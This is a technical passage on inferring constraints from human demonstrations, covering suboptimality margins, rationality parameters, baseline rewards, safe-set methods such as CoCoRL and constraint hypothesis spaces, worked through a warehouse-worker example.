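In their simulations, the median loss from a wrong choice set was zero for every type of error they tested. The worst losses came when the person lacked the best option and the learner also left out options she did have. These were about ten times the worst losses from the milder types of error. The case of the worker who has never heard of the bay is one of the milder types, as long as the learner's map includes every route she knows. The simulations inferred rewards on small grids, so they don't show how often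 a wrong choice set leads the learner to infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

A physical limit tends to affect a demonstrator everywhere, while a rule usually applies only in certain places. If the worker can't carry a parcel over a ledge, she will avoid every such ledge in the building, including those on routes that everyone agrees are open. A car at the limit of its engine will show the same top acceleration on every road. The best test is to check the ability directly, by asking the worker to carry a parcel over a ledge of the same height where no rule could apply, or by looking up the engine's specification. The learner can then include the limit in its model of this demonstrator and leave it out of the constraints it applies to anyone else.

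Control interfaces can also limit what demonstrators do, and the learner may mistake these limits for choices because the recording shows the robot's movements but not the person's struggle with the controls. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected 550 demonstrations in which people used a gamepad to make a simulated robot arm grasp and lift a cube. The gamepad let them move the arm along only one axis at a time, although the robot can move along all of them at once.

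Li and colleagues trained one robot to copy the demonstrators' actions and a second to learn only how close each position was to finishing the task. They estimated this from how many steps remained in the demonstrations. The second robot could then find its own way to the cube, using its full range of movement. On the real arm, the copying robot took 100 seconds and the second robot took 12.

The 100 seconds is the copying robot's time, not a human's, and the other methods in the comparison failed to learn the task even in simulation. Li and colleagues didn't infer any constraints, but their result shows how much time an interface can add. A constraint learner given these demonstrations and a description of the robot's full abilities would treat all the added time as missed reward and search for a constraint to explain it.

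The remedy is to calculate missed reward using only the actions that the demonstrator had. In one of Li and colleagues' simpler tests, a program crossed a grid moving only up, down, left and right. It found the shortest path under that limit, which took 32 moves. The best path with diagonal moves took 24. The demonstration is therefore 8 moves too long if diagonals are counted, but no constraint is needed to explain it if only the four directions are. After the inference, the robot can use diagonal moves again.

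If the controller limits what demonstrators can do, some type of action should be missing in every state and from every person who used that controller. The control mapping will usually confirm this. A method that can forbid actions as well as places, such as Scobee and Sastry's, might forbid all diagonal moves if the controller couldn't produce them. That rule would predict these demonstrators' behavior well but would be wrong for the robot.

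Li and colleagues distinguish their constrained demonstrators from noisy ones. Noisy demonstrators have the same actions available as the robot, and some of their runs are better than others, so a learner can rank the runs to look for good behavior. Constrained demonstrators are competent, but none of their runs contains the best behavior, so ranking or averaging can't recover it. A suboptimality margin doesn't help much either. If the demonstrators took about as long as the copying robot, the margin would have to allow runs more than eight times as long as the best possible one, and then almost no detour would count as evidence of a real rule.

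### Whether she knew

A worker who is wrong about a building's layout may plan perfectly for the layout she believes in. Her records will show no hesitation near the bay and no false starts toward it, and she will make the same mistake every day until someone tells her about the route. Then her behavior will probably change at once. If it changes right after she talks to a colleague, and no rule has changed, that suggests she hadn't known about the route.

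Someone can check the demonstrator's beliefs against the facts by asking her to sketch the routes and estimate how long each takes. The learner can then compute missed reward from her map instead of the true one. Learning how the environment works is a separate task. Zhang and colleagues train their model of the environment on recorded transitions and analyze how errors in it affect the recovered constraint, but those transitions record what happened after each action, not what the demonstrator expected to happen.

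Factual questions are better than asking the demonstrator why she avoids the bay. Armstrong and Mindermann reject simply using people's own accounts of how rational they are, citing research in which people's reports of their values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people overlooked their own biases. Her estimate that the bay takes 9 minutes is easier to trust, because she can give it without judging herself and the engineer can check it with a stopwatch.

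### Whether it was habit or caution

The easiest way to identify a habit is often to look at its history. If the worker learned the long route while builders had the bay closed, her colleagues from that time may take it too, but people who joined later should not. A rule would apply to newcomers as well. Comparing routes by starting date is easy if the warehouse keeps staff records. The comparison can fail if newcomers learn the route by following longer-serving colleagues, so it also helps to ask who trained them.

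Some habits are reasonable over a short period. Suppose the worker would need 20 minutes to explore the bay and find the way through, which would save her 2 minutes a trip. She would recover that time after ten trips, so exploring is worthwhile for someone with a year ahead of her but not for a temporary worker with five trips left. A learner that assumes the wrong time horizon will mistake the temporary worker's sensible choice for missed reward. It therefore helps to ask about the demonstrator's discount factor, which Skalse and Abate examine, before inference.

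Caution varies more than a rule does. If drivers keep below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, many will settle at about the same speed just under it. If each is being careful for her own reasons, one may drive at 85 and another at 93, and both will slow down in rain or with a heavy load. Differences between drivers are good evidence of caution, but agreement is weaker evidence of a rule, because drivers who took the same safety course may all keep the same margin. With only one demonstrator, the learner can't make this comparison. It can only look at whether her margin changes with the danger, and whether she gives it up when she has enough to gain, which ordinary recordings rarely show.

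### Whether she wanted something else

An omitted goal, such as seeing a friend, often depends on something outside the task. The worker may take the long way only on days when the friend is working, or stop for half a minute at the window. Rules don't usually produce these patterns, so the engineer should look for anything unrelated to the bay that predicts the detour. Asking what instructions the worker received also helps. If her supervisor told her to avoid jolting the parcels and the engineer's reward counts only minutes, the reward is already wrong before the engineer infers any constraints.

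Misunderstandings about the task can have the same effect. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person on a grid with a goal square and patches of lava. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The best path under the true reward avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, but she never considered it and took a long path through lava. A robot that assumed she had considered both paths inferred a badly wrong reward. It earned 0.67 less than it would have if it had known which paths she considered, where the goal was worth 2. If the robot had known the true reward, it would have had to assume the lava-free path was prohibited to explain her behavior.

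### Measuring habits with a baseline

Checking these explanations one by one takes time, and some habits are too small for anyone to notice. Scobee and Sastry describe a way to account for many of them at once. They distinguish a generic nominal model, with a simple reward such as minimizing time, from a baseline model, which describes the system at a time when its behavior was well understood. Constraints inferred against a baseline represent changes since that time. The procedure has four steps:

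1. Record people doing the task without the suspected constraint. Use the same people, task and controls as in the later recordings.
2. Learn a reward from these recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that makes the observed behavior most likely.
3. Record them again with the suspected constraint in place.
4. Infer constraints from the new recordings, using the learned reward as the nominal reward.

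Suppose that before any sign went up, the worker took the detour on 19 of 20 trips. The learned reward accounts for this with a penalty for entering the bay, equivalent to about 4.9 minutes. After a sign appears, she takes the detour ten times in a row. Under the learned reward, each detour already has a probability of 95 percent, so forbidding the bay improves the fit by only 0.05 on Scobee and Sastry's scale. Their threshold is 0.1, so the algorithm stops without adding a constraint. With the generic reward, the improvement would have been 2.1, and the algorithm would have forbidden the bay. If she had cut through the bay on 19 of the 20 early trips, the improvement under the learned reward would have been 3.0, and the algorithm would have correctly detected a change.

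This works only if the learned reward can express the habit. If the reward depends only on travel time and can't favor longer trips, the best fit to 19 detours out of 20 is a model in which she chooses at random. The algorithm then still forbids the bay, for the same reason that it forbade the unused route when both routes took 6 minutes.

Scobee and Sastry used this procedure in their test with the 16 volunteers. They learned a distance-based reward from the empty floor, and they let the algorithm forbid squares of floor but not actions because they assumed that people could move freely.

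The algorithm marked only some of the squares that the obstacle covered, but the marked squares made visits to the rest unlikely. A lower stopping threshold would have added the missing squares, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added to the three spurious ones. In their simulations, a lower threshold also increased the share of false constraints, while more demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the data closely even though many of them were false.

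Human habits may explain the three spurious squares. A reward based on distance can capture how directly people walk, but not a preference for the left side of a room. However, the method can produce such errors even without human habits. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), a simulated demonstrator followed the noisy-choice model exactly, and the algorithm received 100 demonstrations. The fifth constraint it inferred was real, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. It is therefore unclear how many of the three squares come from the volunteers and how many from the method.

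### When the baseline misleads

The baseline can't capture caution that appears only near a hazard. People crossing an empty room have nothing to avoid, so the learned reward contains no preference for keeping clear. When an obstacle appears, they leave some space as they walk around it, and the learner infers a constraint that is real but too large, because it covers the space as well as the obstacle. The warehouse has the same problem if someone records the baseline on Sundays, when the forklifts are parked. The worker cuts through the bay on Sunday and goes around it on Monday, so the learner infers a rule against entering the bay on weekdays. A partial remedy is to record the same people walking around an object whose edges are known, measure how much space they leave, and allow for it when inferring the constraint.

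People can also become more skilled, get tired or hear about a shorter route between the two recordings, and the learner then attributes the difference to the constraint. Recording the two sets close together reduces this problem, and repeating the baseline afterwards would show whether people have changed. In many cases, researchers can't record a baseline. A bartender can't practice serving customers without customers, and most researchers can't have a highway's speed limit removed. The learner then needs a generic reward, and the separate checks on ability, knowledge and goals matter more.

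The most dangerous failure happens when the constraint was already in force during the baseline. Suppose the worker took the detour on those 19 early trips because her supervisor had told her to, and the one trip through the bay was a lapse. The learned reward then represents a real rule as a preference worth 4.9 minutes, and the algorithm infers no constraint. A robot that uses this reward will avoid the bay on ordinary days. But if the detour takes 20 minutes, the route through the bay will count as only 8.9 minutes, and the robot will drive in among the forklifts.

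## Choosing how much optimality to assume

Even after someone has talked to the warehouse worker and checked what she can do, part of her behavior may stay unexplained. The learner then needs an assumption about how close she came to the best permitted performance. The closer it assumes she came, the more of her missed reward it attributes to prohibitions, but if it assumes she fell well short, it misses more of the real rules.

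### How much the assumption contributes

The table shows how many sets of forbidden squares remain possible in Chou and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid after each of the four demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit if the paths are only known to be safe | Sets that fit if the paths are also the shortest permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

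In the middle column, the learner knows only that the squares on a demonstrated path are allowed. After four demonstrations, nobody has entered eight of the squares. Any combination of those eight could be forbidden, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible answers. One of them is that nothing is forbidden, so the learner can't establish that any square is off limits.

The right-hand column adds the condition that every shorter path contains a forbidden square. Forbidding extra unvisited squares never conflicts with this condition, so the answer that forbids all eight is never ruled out. Three answers remain, and they differ on only two squares, so all three forbid the other six. The learner's certainty about those six comes entirely from the assumption that the demonstrators took the shortest permitted paths. That assumption is true in this grid, but if a demonstrator had walked around an open square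 out of habit, the learner could have concluded with the same certainty that the square was forbidden.

### A margin for imperfect runs

Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators with a suboptimality margin, written δ. They assume that a demonstration ξ costs at most a fraction δ more than the best permitted run ξ*:

$$c(\xi^*)\;\le\; c(\xi)\;\le\;(1+\delta)\,c(\xi^*).$$

The learner then counts a run as certainly forbidden only if its cost is below c(ξ)/(1+δ). If such a run were permitted, the best permitted run would cost no more than it does, so the demonstration would exceed the best cost by more than a fraction δ, which contradicts the assumption.

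The worker's detour takes 6 minutes. With δ = 0.25, the learner infers that every route under 6/1.25 = 4.8 minutes is forbidden, including the 4-minute route through the bay. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is 6/1.5 = 4 minutes. The bay route isn't below that, so the learner infers no constraint.

Now suppose the site does forbid entering the bay, and the worker obeys and finishes her trip as fast as the rule allows. Her records are the same as before, so with δ = 0.5 the learner misses the rule. In general, if a demonstrator is otherwise perfect, the learner detects a rule only when it makes her trip more than 1 + δ times as long. No choice of δ gives the right answer both with the rule and without it.

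For a given δ, slower demonstrations produce more prohibitions. If the worker takes 7 minutes to go around, the line for δ = 0.5 rises to 4.67 minutes, and the learner forbids the bay. So δ has to be large enough to cover the slowest run the learner uses. When the worker has done the same task many times, it is safer to use only her fastest run, because δ then has to cover only that run.

An engineer can sometimes tell from the records that δ is too small. If the worker took 6 minutes on Monday and 4.5 on Tuesday for the same trip, and both runs were permitted, the best permitted time is at most 4.5 minutes. Monday's run took at least 33 percent longer than that best time, so δ must be at least 0.33. Another warning sign is a demonstration that enters a cell the learner had marked as certainly forbidden. Chou and colleagues respond by deleting the sampled run that led to the mark. An engineer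 could also raise δ everywhere, since the same error may affect places that no demonstration has visited.

An engineer can't tell from records of the walks whether δ is large enough, because a hundred identical 6-minute walks could come from a perfect demonstrator following a rule or from a worker with a fixed habit. Trips where the engineer already knows every rule are better evidence, because the engineer can divide the worker's time by the best possible time. Even these trips won't reveal a habit that the worker has only at the loading bay.

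A single fractional margin also fits some trips better than others. Suppose the worker loses about a minute on every trip looking for a trolley. That is 25 percent of a 4-minute trip but 5 percent of a 20-minute one. A margin of 0.25 covers the delay on the short trip, but on the long trip it allows 5 minutes, so a rule that adds 4 minutes would go undetected. An allowance of one minute plus a small percentage would fit her behavior better.

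### What the margin removes

A margin removes many of the sampled runs that differ from the demonstration at only one point, and those are the runs that show which cell is forbidden. Suppose the worker crosses 20 squares of open floor and swings diagonally around one of them. Her path is 20.83 squares long instead of 20, which is 4 percent longer, so δ = 0.05 stops the learner from forbidding the square she went around. But she would have taken the same path if a crate had been on that square, and the learner would have missed the crate too.

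This works only if the learner compares the costs of whole runs. Over the two steps where she swung out, her path was 41 percent longer than the straight one. Software that samples short segments and applies the 5 percent margin to each would still forbid the square, because a run can stay within the margin overall and exceed it in one segment.

Chou and colleagues note that discarding every run above c/(1+δ) may leave little to learn from when δ is large. Their alternative keeps the runs between c/(1+δ) and c and gives each a probability p of being forbidden. Each cell's unknown O(z) then becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers along a sampled run must add up to at least that run's p.

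They used such a band in their test with human drivers, with the probability falling from 1 at 90 percent of the demonstration's cost to 0 at 100 percent. The lower edge corresponds to a δ of about 0.11. They tried only this band, so we can't tell whether a wider one would have reduced the test's error, which was the highest of all their experiments, or how much of that error came from the drivers.

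Chou and colleagues also state that, with probabilities, the recovered region is no longer guaranteed to stay inside the real one. The same band would not help the worker either. For a 6-minute walk, it gives a 5.7-minute route a one-half probability of being forbidden, but it treats every route under 5.4 minutes, including the one through the bay, as certainly forbidden.

### When the score is a reward instead of a cost

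The method in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* applies a margin to rewards. It trains a policy, collects the policy's runs, and keeps a run τ as potentially forbidden only if

$$(1-\delta)\,r(\tau)\;\ge\; r(\text{demonstration from the same start}).$$

Peng and Billard let the user set δ according to how much they trust the demonstrators. In their tests, δ was 0 for a robot arm moving in two dimensions and 0.03 for one moving in three. The demonstrations came from simulated agents that were deliberately made somewhat suboptimal, so these values have not been tested on human lapses.

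The formula works as intended only if rewards are positive, but in both of those tasks the reward was the negative of the path length. Suppose a demonstration is 1 meter long and scores −1. With δ = 0.03, the condition accepts any run that scores −1.031 or better, which includes runs 3 percent longer than the demonstration. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the margin made the filter looser instead of stricter. Anyone who reuses the method with a negative reward should state the margin in terms of cost, as Chou and colleagues do.

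Positive rewards have a related problem, because the fraction by which the worker falls short depends on where zero is. If she earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one per minute, the detour earns 4 and the bay route earns 6, so she falls short by a third. If a delivery earns 100 points, the totals are 94 and 96, and she falls short by 2 percent. With a 5 percent margin, the learner would forbid the bay in the first case but not the second, although the worker's choices and the times are the same.

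The method's second allowance is a distance threshold. The method treats a point on a high-scoring run as reliably forbidden only if the point lies farther than the threshold from the nearest demonstrated point. This should keep it from mistaking small wobbles for constraints, but it can't keep it from marking the bay as forbidden, because the bay lies far from anywhere the worker walks. Peng and Billard say that the threshold reflects the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region and can be tricky to choose. For a simulated running robot, they set it by guessing that about 80 percent of the points an unconstrained policy visits were forbidden.

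In the three-dimensional task, two versions of the method found 94 and nearly 100 percent of the forbidden space, but only 48 and 42 percent of the space they marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. Robots that followed the learned constraints broke the real ones in fewer than 1 percent of steps. Both versions would therefore score well on a test that measures only safety, which would not show how much open space they close off.

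Another of their tests deliberately treats a preference as a constraint. The robot arm can move at up to 0.58 meters per second in each direction, and Peng and Billard imagine users who want it to move more slowly, at no more than 0.19 meters per second vertically. The learner recovered these limits fairly well from 30 simulated demonstrations. This is the right result if the users want every robot to respect their preference. But if they moved the arm slowly because the controls were awkward, the method would learn the same limits, and δ would help only if it were large enough to cover the lost time.

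### Noisy choice and the rationality parameter

A margin treats every lapse smaller than δ alike and rules out every larger one. A noisy-choice model allows lapses of any size but makes large ones less likely, at a rate set by the rationality parameter β. Scobee and Sastry leave β implicit in the reward's units, but stating it explicitly with its own unit is safer. At β = 1 per minute, a person choosing between two open routes that differ by 2 minutes picks the shorter one 88 percent of the time, but at β = 0.1 per minute, only 55 percent.

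*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares a learner that assumes β = 1 with one that estimates β first, using simulated people moving through small grids. When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner that estimated β did much better, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If a person chooses perfectly, her true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. But if she makes a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to her behavior under her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They conclude that a learner without a good estimate should err toward a low β.

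This advice concerns inferring rewards, and only part of it carries over to constraints. A high β does make each detour look like stronger evidence of a rule. But a low β also creates spurious constraints, because the model then predicts that people will use bad routes, and forbidding those routes accounts for why they don't. Suppose the warehouse has a third corridor that takes 15 minutes and that nobody uses. At β = 1, the model predicts almost no trips through it. At β = 0.1, once Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has forbidden the bay, the model predicts that the worker will take the 15-minute corridor on 29 percent of her trips. Forbidding it improves the fit by 0.34 on the algorithm's scale, well above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids a corridor that she avoids only because it is slow. In this warehouse, β has to be above about 0.25 to prevent that.

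### Measuring β

A guess at β can be too high or too low, so it makes sense to measure it. Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving a person a known reward, recording what she does, and picking the β that makes her choices most probable. Their simulations used four known rewards with five recordings each. This method suits constraint inference well because the reward is already known, so the engineer only needs a task with no unknown constraints.

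Suppose the worker has to choose between two routes that everyone agrees are open, one of which is 2 minutes shorter, and she takes the shorter one on 17 of 20 trips. The best estimate of β is the logarithm of the odds divided by the difference in time:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\ln(17/3)}{2}\approx 0.87 \text{ per minute}.$$

If she takes the shorter route on all 20 trips, the best estimate of β is infinite, which would mean she could never make a mistake anywhere. Twenty trips are too few to support that. Someone who errs 14 percent of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9, still has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 20 trips.

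Ghosal and colleagues also tested their approach on seven people, who moved through a grid with controls made deliberately slippery. Estimating β from each person's behavior on four rewards led to better inferences about a fifth reward than assuming β = 1. When the same people only had to say which of two runs they preferred, they were nearly optimal, so a β measured from those comparisons would have overstated their skill with the controls. The sample is small, but the results support measuring β with the same controls the demonstrator uses in the recordings.

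The measurement works less well when errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalue later rewards, people who attend mainly to the most intense moments, and people who are too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. Estimating β helped for the first two groups but not for the optimists and pessimists, whose best-fitting β changed considerably from one reward to another. A warehouse worker who thinks the bay is slower than it is resembles a pessimist, and her β on familiar corridors is a poor predictor of how likely she is to avoid the bay.

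An engineer cannot skip the separate measurement by estimating β and the constraint together from the worker's detours. If the learner forbids the bay and she has only one route left, her detours have probability 1 whatever β is, so they provide no information about β. If the learner leaves the bay open, the detours are most likely at β = 0, where each has probability 1/2. The joint estimate therefore always includes the prohibition.

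Measuring β for each person separately helps when demonstrators differ. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) give each demonstrator i a precision βᵢ and a bias εᵢ that shifts how that person values the features of the task. Their method estimates these together with a shared reward and gives more weight to the more precise demonstrators.

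The bias term εᵢ can describe a habit, such as always disliking the bay, whereas a low βᵢ can describe only random lapses. Beliaev and Pedarsani infer rewards, but one could instead fix the reward and estimate a shared constraint. The learner would then attribute what everyone has in common to the constraint, and what is peculiar to each person to that person. With one demonstrator, it could not tell her bias from a constraint. Even with many demonstrators, separating the shared and personal parts requires a further assumption, because Beliaev and Pedarsani prove only that the true reward is one of several best-fitting answers.

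### Ten detours by one person

The worker takes the detour on all ten trips. Suppose the learner initially gives a 5 percent chance that a bay like this is off limits. At β = 1 per minute, the noisy-choice model gives ten detours a probability of about 6 in 10 billion if there is no rule and 1 if there is. The records therefore multiply the odds of a rule by about 1.7 billion, which makes the learner nearly certain that there is one.

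Lowering β weakens the evidence for a rule surprisingly little. At β = 0.1 the worker barely cares about time, but ten detours still multiply the odds of a rule by about 2,900, raising its probability to 99.4 percent. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the detours still multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

This near certainty comes from treating the ten trips as independent choices, which they are not if she has a fixed habit.

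Suppose that 5 percent of workers take the long way from fixed habit even when no rule exists. If there is no rule, ten detours now have a probability of slightly more than 5 percent, because the worker may be one of those people. With p for the initial chance of a rule, h for the share of workers with the habit and q for the probability that anyone else takes a single detour, the chance of a rule after n detours is

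$$P(\text{rule}\mid n \text{ detours})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\big[h+(1-h)\,q^{\,n}\big]} .$$

With p = h = 0.05 and β = 1, the chance of a rule after ten detours is about 51 percent. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Workers with a fixed habit | β = 1 per minute | β = 0.1 per minute | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.9999% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
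| 20% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

Once the model includes the habit, the answer depends on the share of workers who have it and hardly at all on β. An engineer can estimate that share by watching people where no rule exists.

More recordings of the same worker don't help much either. In the 5 percent case, the chance of a rule is 24 percent after one detour, 45 percent after two and just over 50 percent after three. It then stays near 51 percent however many more detours the learner observes, because repetition can multiply the odds by at most 1/h, which is 20 here. One detour from each of ten workers would be much stronger evidence if their habits are independent. If one colleague trained all ten, they may count as little more than one person.

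Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids part of this problem but creates another. Its stopping rule uses the improvement in fit per demonstration, because the total probability of the demonstrations depends on how many there are. This keeps ten detours from counting as ten times the evidence, but it also means that a single detour counts as much as ten. At β = 1, forbidding the bay improves the fit by 2.1 per demonstration after either one trip or ten, far above the threshold of 0.1.

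No value of β prevents this. If the worker always takes the detour, the improvement is ln(1 + e^{2β}), which is at least 0.69 for any nonnegative β. Only a reward that already favors the detour, such as one learned from a baseline, can bring the improvement below the threshold.

### Claiming only what the demonstrations show to be safe

A learner can also assume nothing about skill. It then has no basis for inferring that anything is forbidden, but it can still identify which behavior is safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method, CoCoRL, which works without knowledge of the demonstrators' goals, even if those goals differ.

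CoCoRL describes each demonstrator's policy πᵢ by a list of totals f(πᵢ), such as the average time per trip spent in each part of the building, with later moments counting less. It assumes that every constraint is a ceiling on a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies both stay under a ceiling, any mixture of them does too, since the mixture's total lies between theirs. Lindner and colleagues therefore define the safe set as every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals:

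$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi \;:\; f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\, f(\pi_i),\;\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

Every policy in this set provably satisfies the true constraints as long as the demonstrators were safe, even if they were far from optimal.

If one warehouse worker always goes around the bay and another always walks through it, and neither is breaking a rule, a robot may mix the two routes in any proportion. If the records cover only the worker who goes around, the safe set contains only policies that spend no time in the bay. The robot then takes the detour, just as it would if the learner had inferred a prohibition.

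Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the safe set, some goals and constraints would make all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe. The learner can therefore claim only that the bay has not been shown to be safe, which is weaker than claiming it is forbidden. This distinction is easy to lose because the method represents the safe set as a list of cost functions and ceilings, the same form that inferred constraints take. Lindner and colleagues themselves use the list as constraints on new tasks. An engineer who copied it into a set of site rules would turn the worker's habit into a rule.

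The guarantee also depends on the choice of totals. Suppose people pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and the only total is average sideways position. A robot that walks straight into the pillar is halfway between the two groups, so it falls inside the set. The proof doesn't cover this case, because no ceiling on sideways position can express "avoid the pillar". If the totals instead record the time spent in each square of floor, mixing the two groups never adds time in the pillar's square.

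Dropping the optimality assumption makes CoCoRL vulnerable to unsafe demonstrations. If one demonstrator breaks a rule, the method treats the violation as safe and the robot may copy it. Lindner and colleagues list safe demonstrations as a main assumption and leave unsafe ones to future work.

### The cost of using only the safe set

The robot is limited to what the demonstrators did between them. If every driver stays well under the speed limit out of caution, the safe set stops at the average speed of the fastest driver, and more recordings of cautious drivers will not extend it. Lindner and colleagues show that a robot confined to the set eventually does as well as the true constraints allow if the demonstrators are optimal for varied goals, or choose noisily according to β. So the method doesn't need skilled demonstrators to be safe, but the proof that the robot will eventually perform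 well relies on an assumption about their skill.

The proof for noisy demonstrators also guarantees little for ordinary numbers of demonstrations. With two totals, a permitted set with four corners, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, its formula requires about 2 billion demonstrations to be 95 percent sure that the robot loses nothing.

The simulations needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, a car had to cross a four-way intersection while respecting limits such as speed and distance from other cars. The demonstrations came from synthetic drivers with different goals. The car stayed safe throughout, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With fewer, the search sometimes found no usable policy inside the safe set, and the car used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward.

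In one of the same tests, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight ahead. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL remained safe in both. Methods that learned a penalty instead of a constraint usually avoided crashes, but they often violated speed and distance limits when these conflicted with the reward.

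A set that contains only what is certainly safe may be too small to use. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home. Unless the demonstrations happened to press against every obstacle, few paths are certain to be safe. The region that satisfies every possible constraint can even split into separate pieces, with the start in one and the goal in another.

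They assume little about the demonstrator's skill, only that small changes could not have improved a demonstration by much. They find every constraint of a given shape that fits the demonstrations under this assumption and assign probabilities to them. The robot then plans a path that is safe with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, and updates the probabilities with what it senses on the way. It can therefore act without first deciding which constraint is correct.

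The approach suits physical obstacles, since an arm can detect that something blocks it. It is harder to apply to the loading bay, because a robot can enter without meeting a wall and still not know whether the site allows robots there.

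## Limiting which constraints can be inferred

An engineer who needs an actual list of prohibitions can make errors less likely by limiting which ones the learner may consider. Papers call the set of these candidate constraints the constraint hypothesis space. A good limit removes most of the false constraints that arise by chance. It removes far fewer of those that come from demonstrators' habits, because "no pedestrians in the loading bay" is a sensible candidate at almost any site.

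### The best fit forbids everything else

Suppose the learner may forbid any combination of squares and steps. A floor of 81 squares with 8 possible steps from each has up to 648 pairs of square and step, and so up to 2⁶⁴⁸ constraint sets. With this much freedom, the best-fitting set under Scobee and Sastry's method forbids every pair the demonstrator did not use.

Nobody could use the result as a rule. A robot that obeyed it could step only where the worker had stepped, in the directions she had taken, so a trolley left in the corridor would leave it stuck. The engineer also couldn't learn anything about the bay from it, because it would forbid the bay just as it would forbid the open floor a foot to the left of the worker's usual path.

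### A library of plausible rules

One solution is to list the constraints that might really exist and let the learner choose only from those. Scobee and Sastry suggest such a library and point to earlier work by McPherson and colleagues that calculated a family of likely unsafe sets.

Restricting the learner to a library of possible constraints can keep it from inferring one that is too tight. Suppose cautious drivers keep to 90 km/h where the limit is 100. A learner that allows any number as the limit infers 90. If the library holds only the limits that the highway authority posts, say 80, 100 and 120, the demonstrations rule out 80, and 100 fits them better than 120. The learner then infers the true limit even though nobody drove at it. But if every driver had stayed below 80, it would infer 80.

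The library helps less in the warehouse. It stops the learner from forbidding a single square of open floor that the worker swings around, since no site has such a rule, but the learner can still forbid the bay. If she detours because of a ledge and the library has no entry for ledges, the learner has to explain the detour with whichever entry fits. Adding "can't climb the ledge with a parcel" produces a tie with that entry, because both rule out the same route. The tie is still useful because the engineer can see from it that the site needs checking.

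### One candidate at a time

Scobee and Sastry's own method doesn't need a library. Its candidates are single states, single actions and single features, where a feature is a property such as "inside the bay". For the 81 squares and 8 steps, this leaves about 90 candidates. The algorithm builds up its answer from them:

1. For each candidate, calculate what share of runs would break it at least once, according to the current model.
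2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share to the model.
4. Repeat until the next candidate improves the fit too little.

Choosing the best next candidate each time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the loss is limited. After two rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair would. The minimum is 70 percent after three rounds and never falls below 63 percent. This guarantee covers only fit, so a set that removes a lot of probability may not contain any real constraints.

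The third step also favors broad candidates. Suppose the site's real rule is to keep off the forklift lane inside the bay, and the worker never enters the bay. The candidate "inside the bay" removes every run that "on the forklift lane" removes, plus any run that enters the bay without crossing the lane. So the learner never ranks the lane above the whole bay, and it will usually report a rule that is too strict. This couldn't happen if the engineer had not defined a feature for the whole bay.

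### Charging for size

Another approach is to let the learner combine candidates freely but make each one cost something. Liu, Xu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{C}\;\log P(\text{runs that } C \text{ removes})-\alpha\,|C| ,$$

where |C| is the size of the constraint set and α is the price per unit of size. Taken literally, this formula can never return an empty answer. A set that removes nothing has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so forbidding something wins at any price.

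The problem disappears if the first term measures how much the constraints improve the fit. Forbidding the bay after ten detours improves the fit by 2.1 at β = 1, so the learner forbids the bay unless the penalty is above 2.1. With a penalty that high, the learner would also miss a real rule supported by the same ten detours.

The effect of a size penalty also depends on how size is measured. Suppose the bay covers 40 squares and each forbidden square adds a penalty of 0.1. Forbidding the whole bay then adds 4, which is more than the gain, but forbidding only the square in the doorway adds 0.1 and blocks the same route. A moderate penalty per square therefore makes the false constraint smaller without removing it. If the engineer counts features instead, forbidding the whole bay also adds only 0.1.

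Scobee and Sastry considered penalizing the size of the constraint set but instead added candidates one at a time, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Anwar and colleagues can use a penalty because they train a network instead of searching through sets. The penalty for each run is a fixed weight below 1, multiplied by how far the network's rating ζ falls below "allowed". For a run that only the learner takes, training pushes ζ down with strength 1/ζ, which is always more than 1, while the penalty pushes it up with a strength below 1. If training averages both terms over runs in the same way, the penalty can slow the fall in ζ but can't reverse it.

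### When to stop adding constraints

Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a model predicts the runs that people actually made:

$$D(P_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_{\text{demo}}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{demo}}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)} .$$

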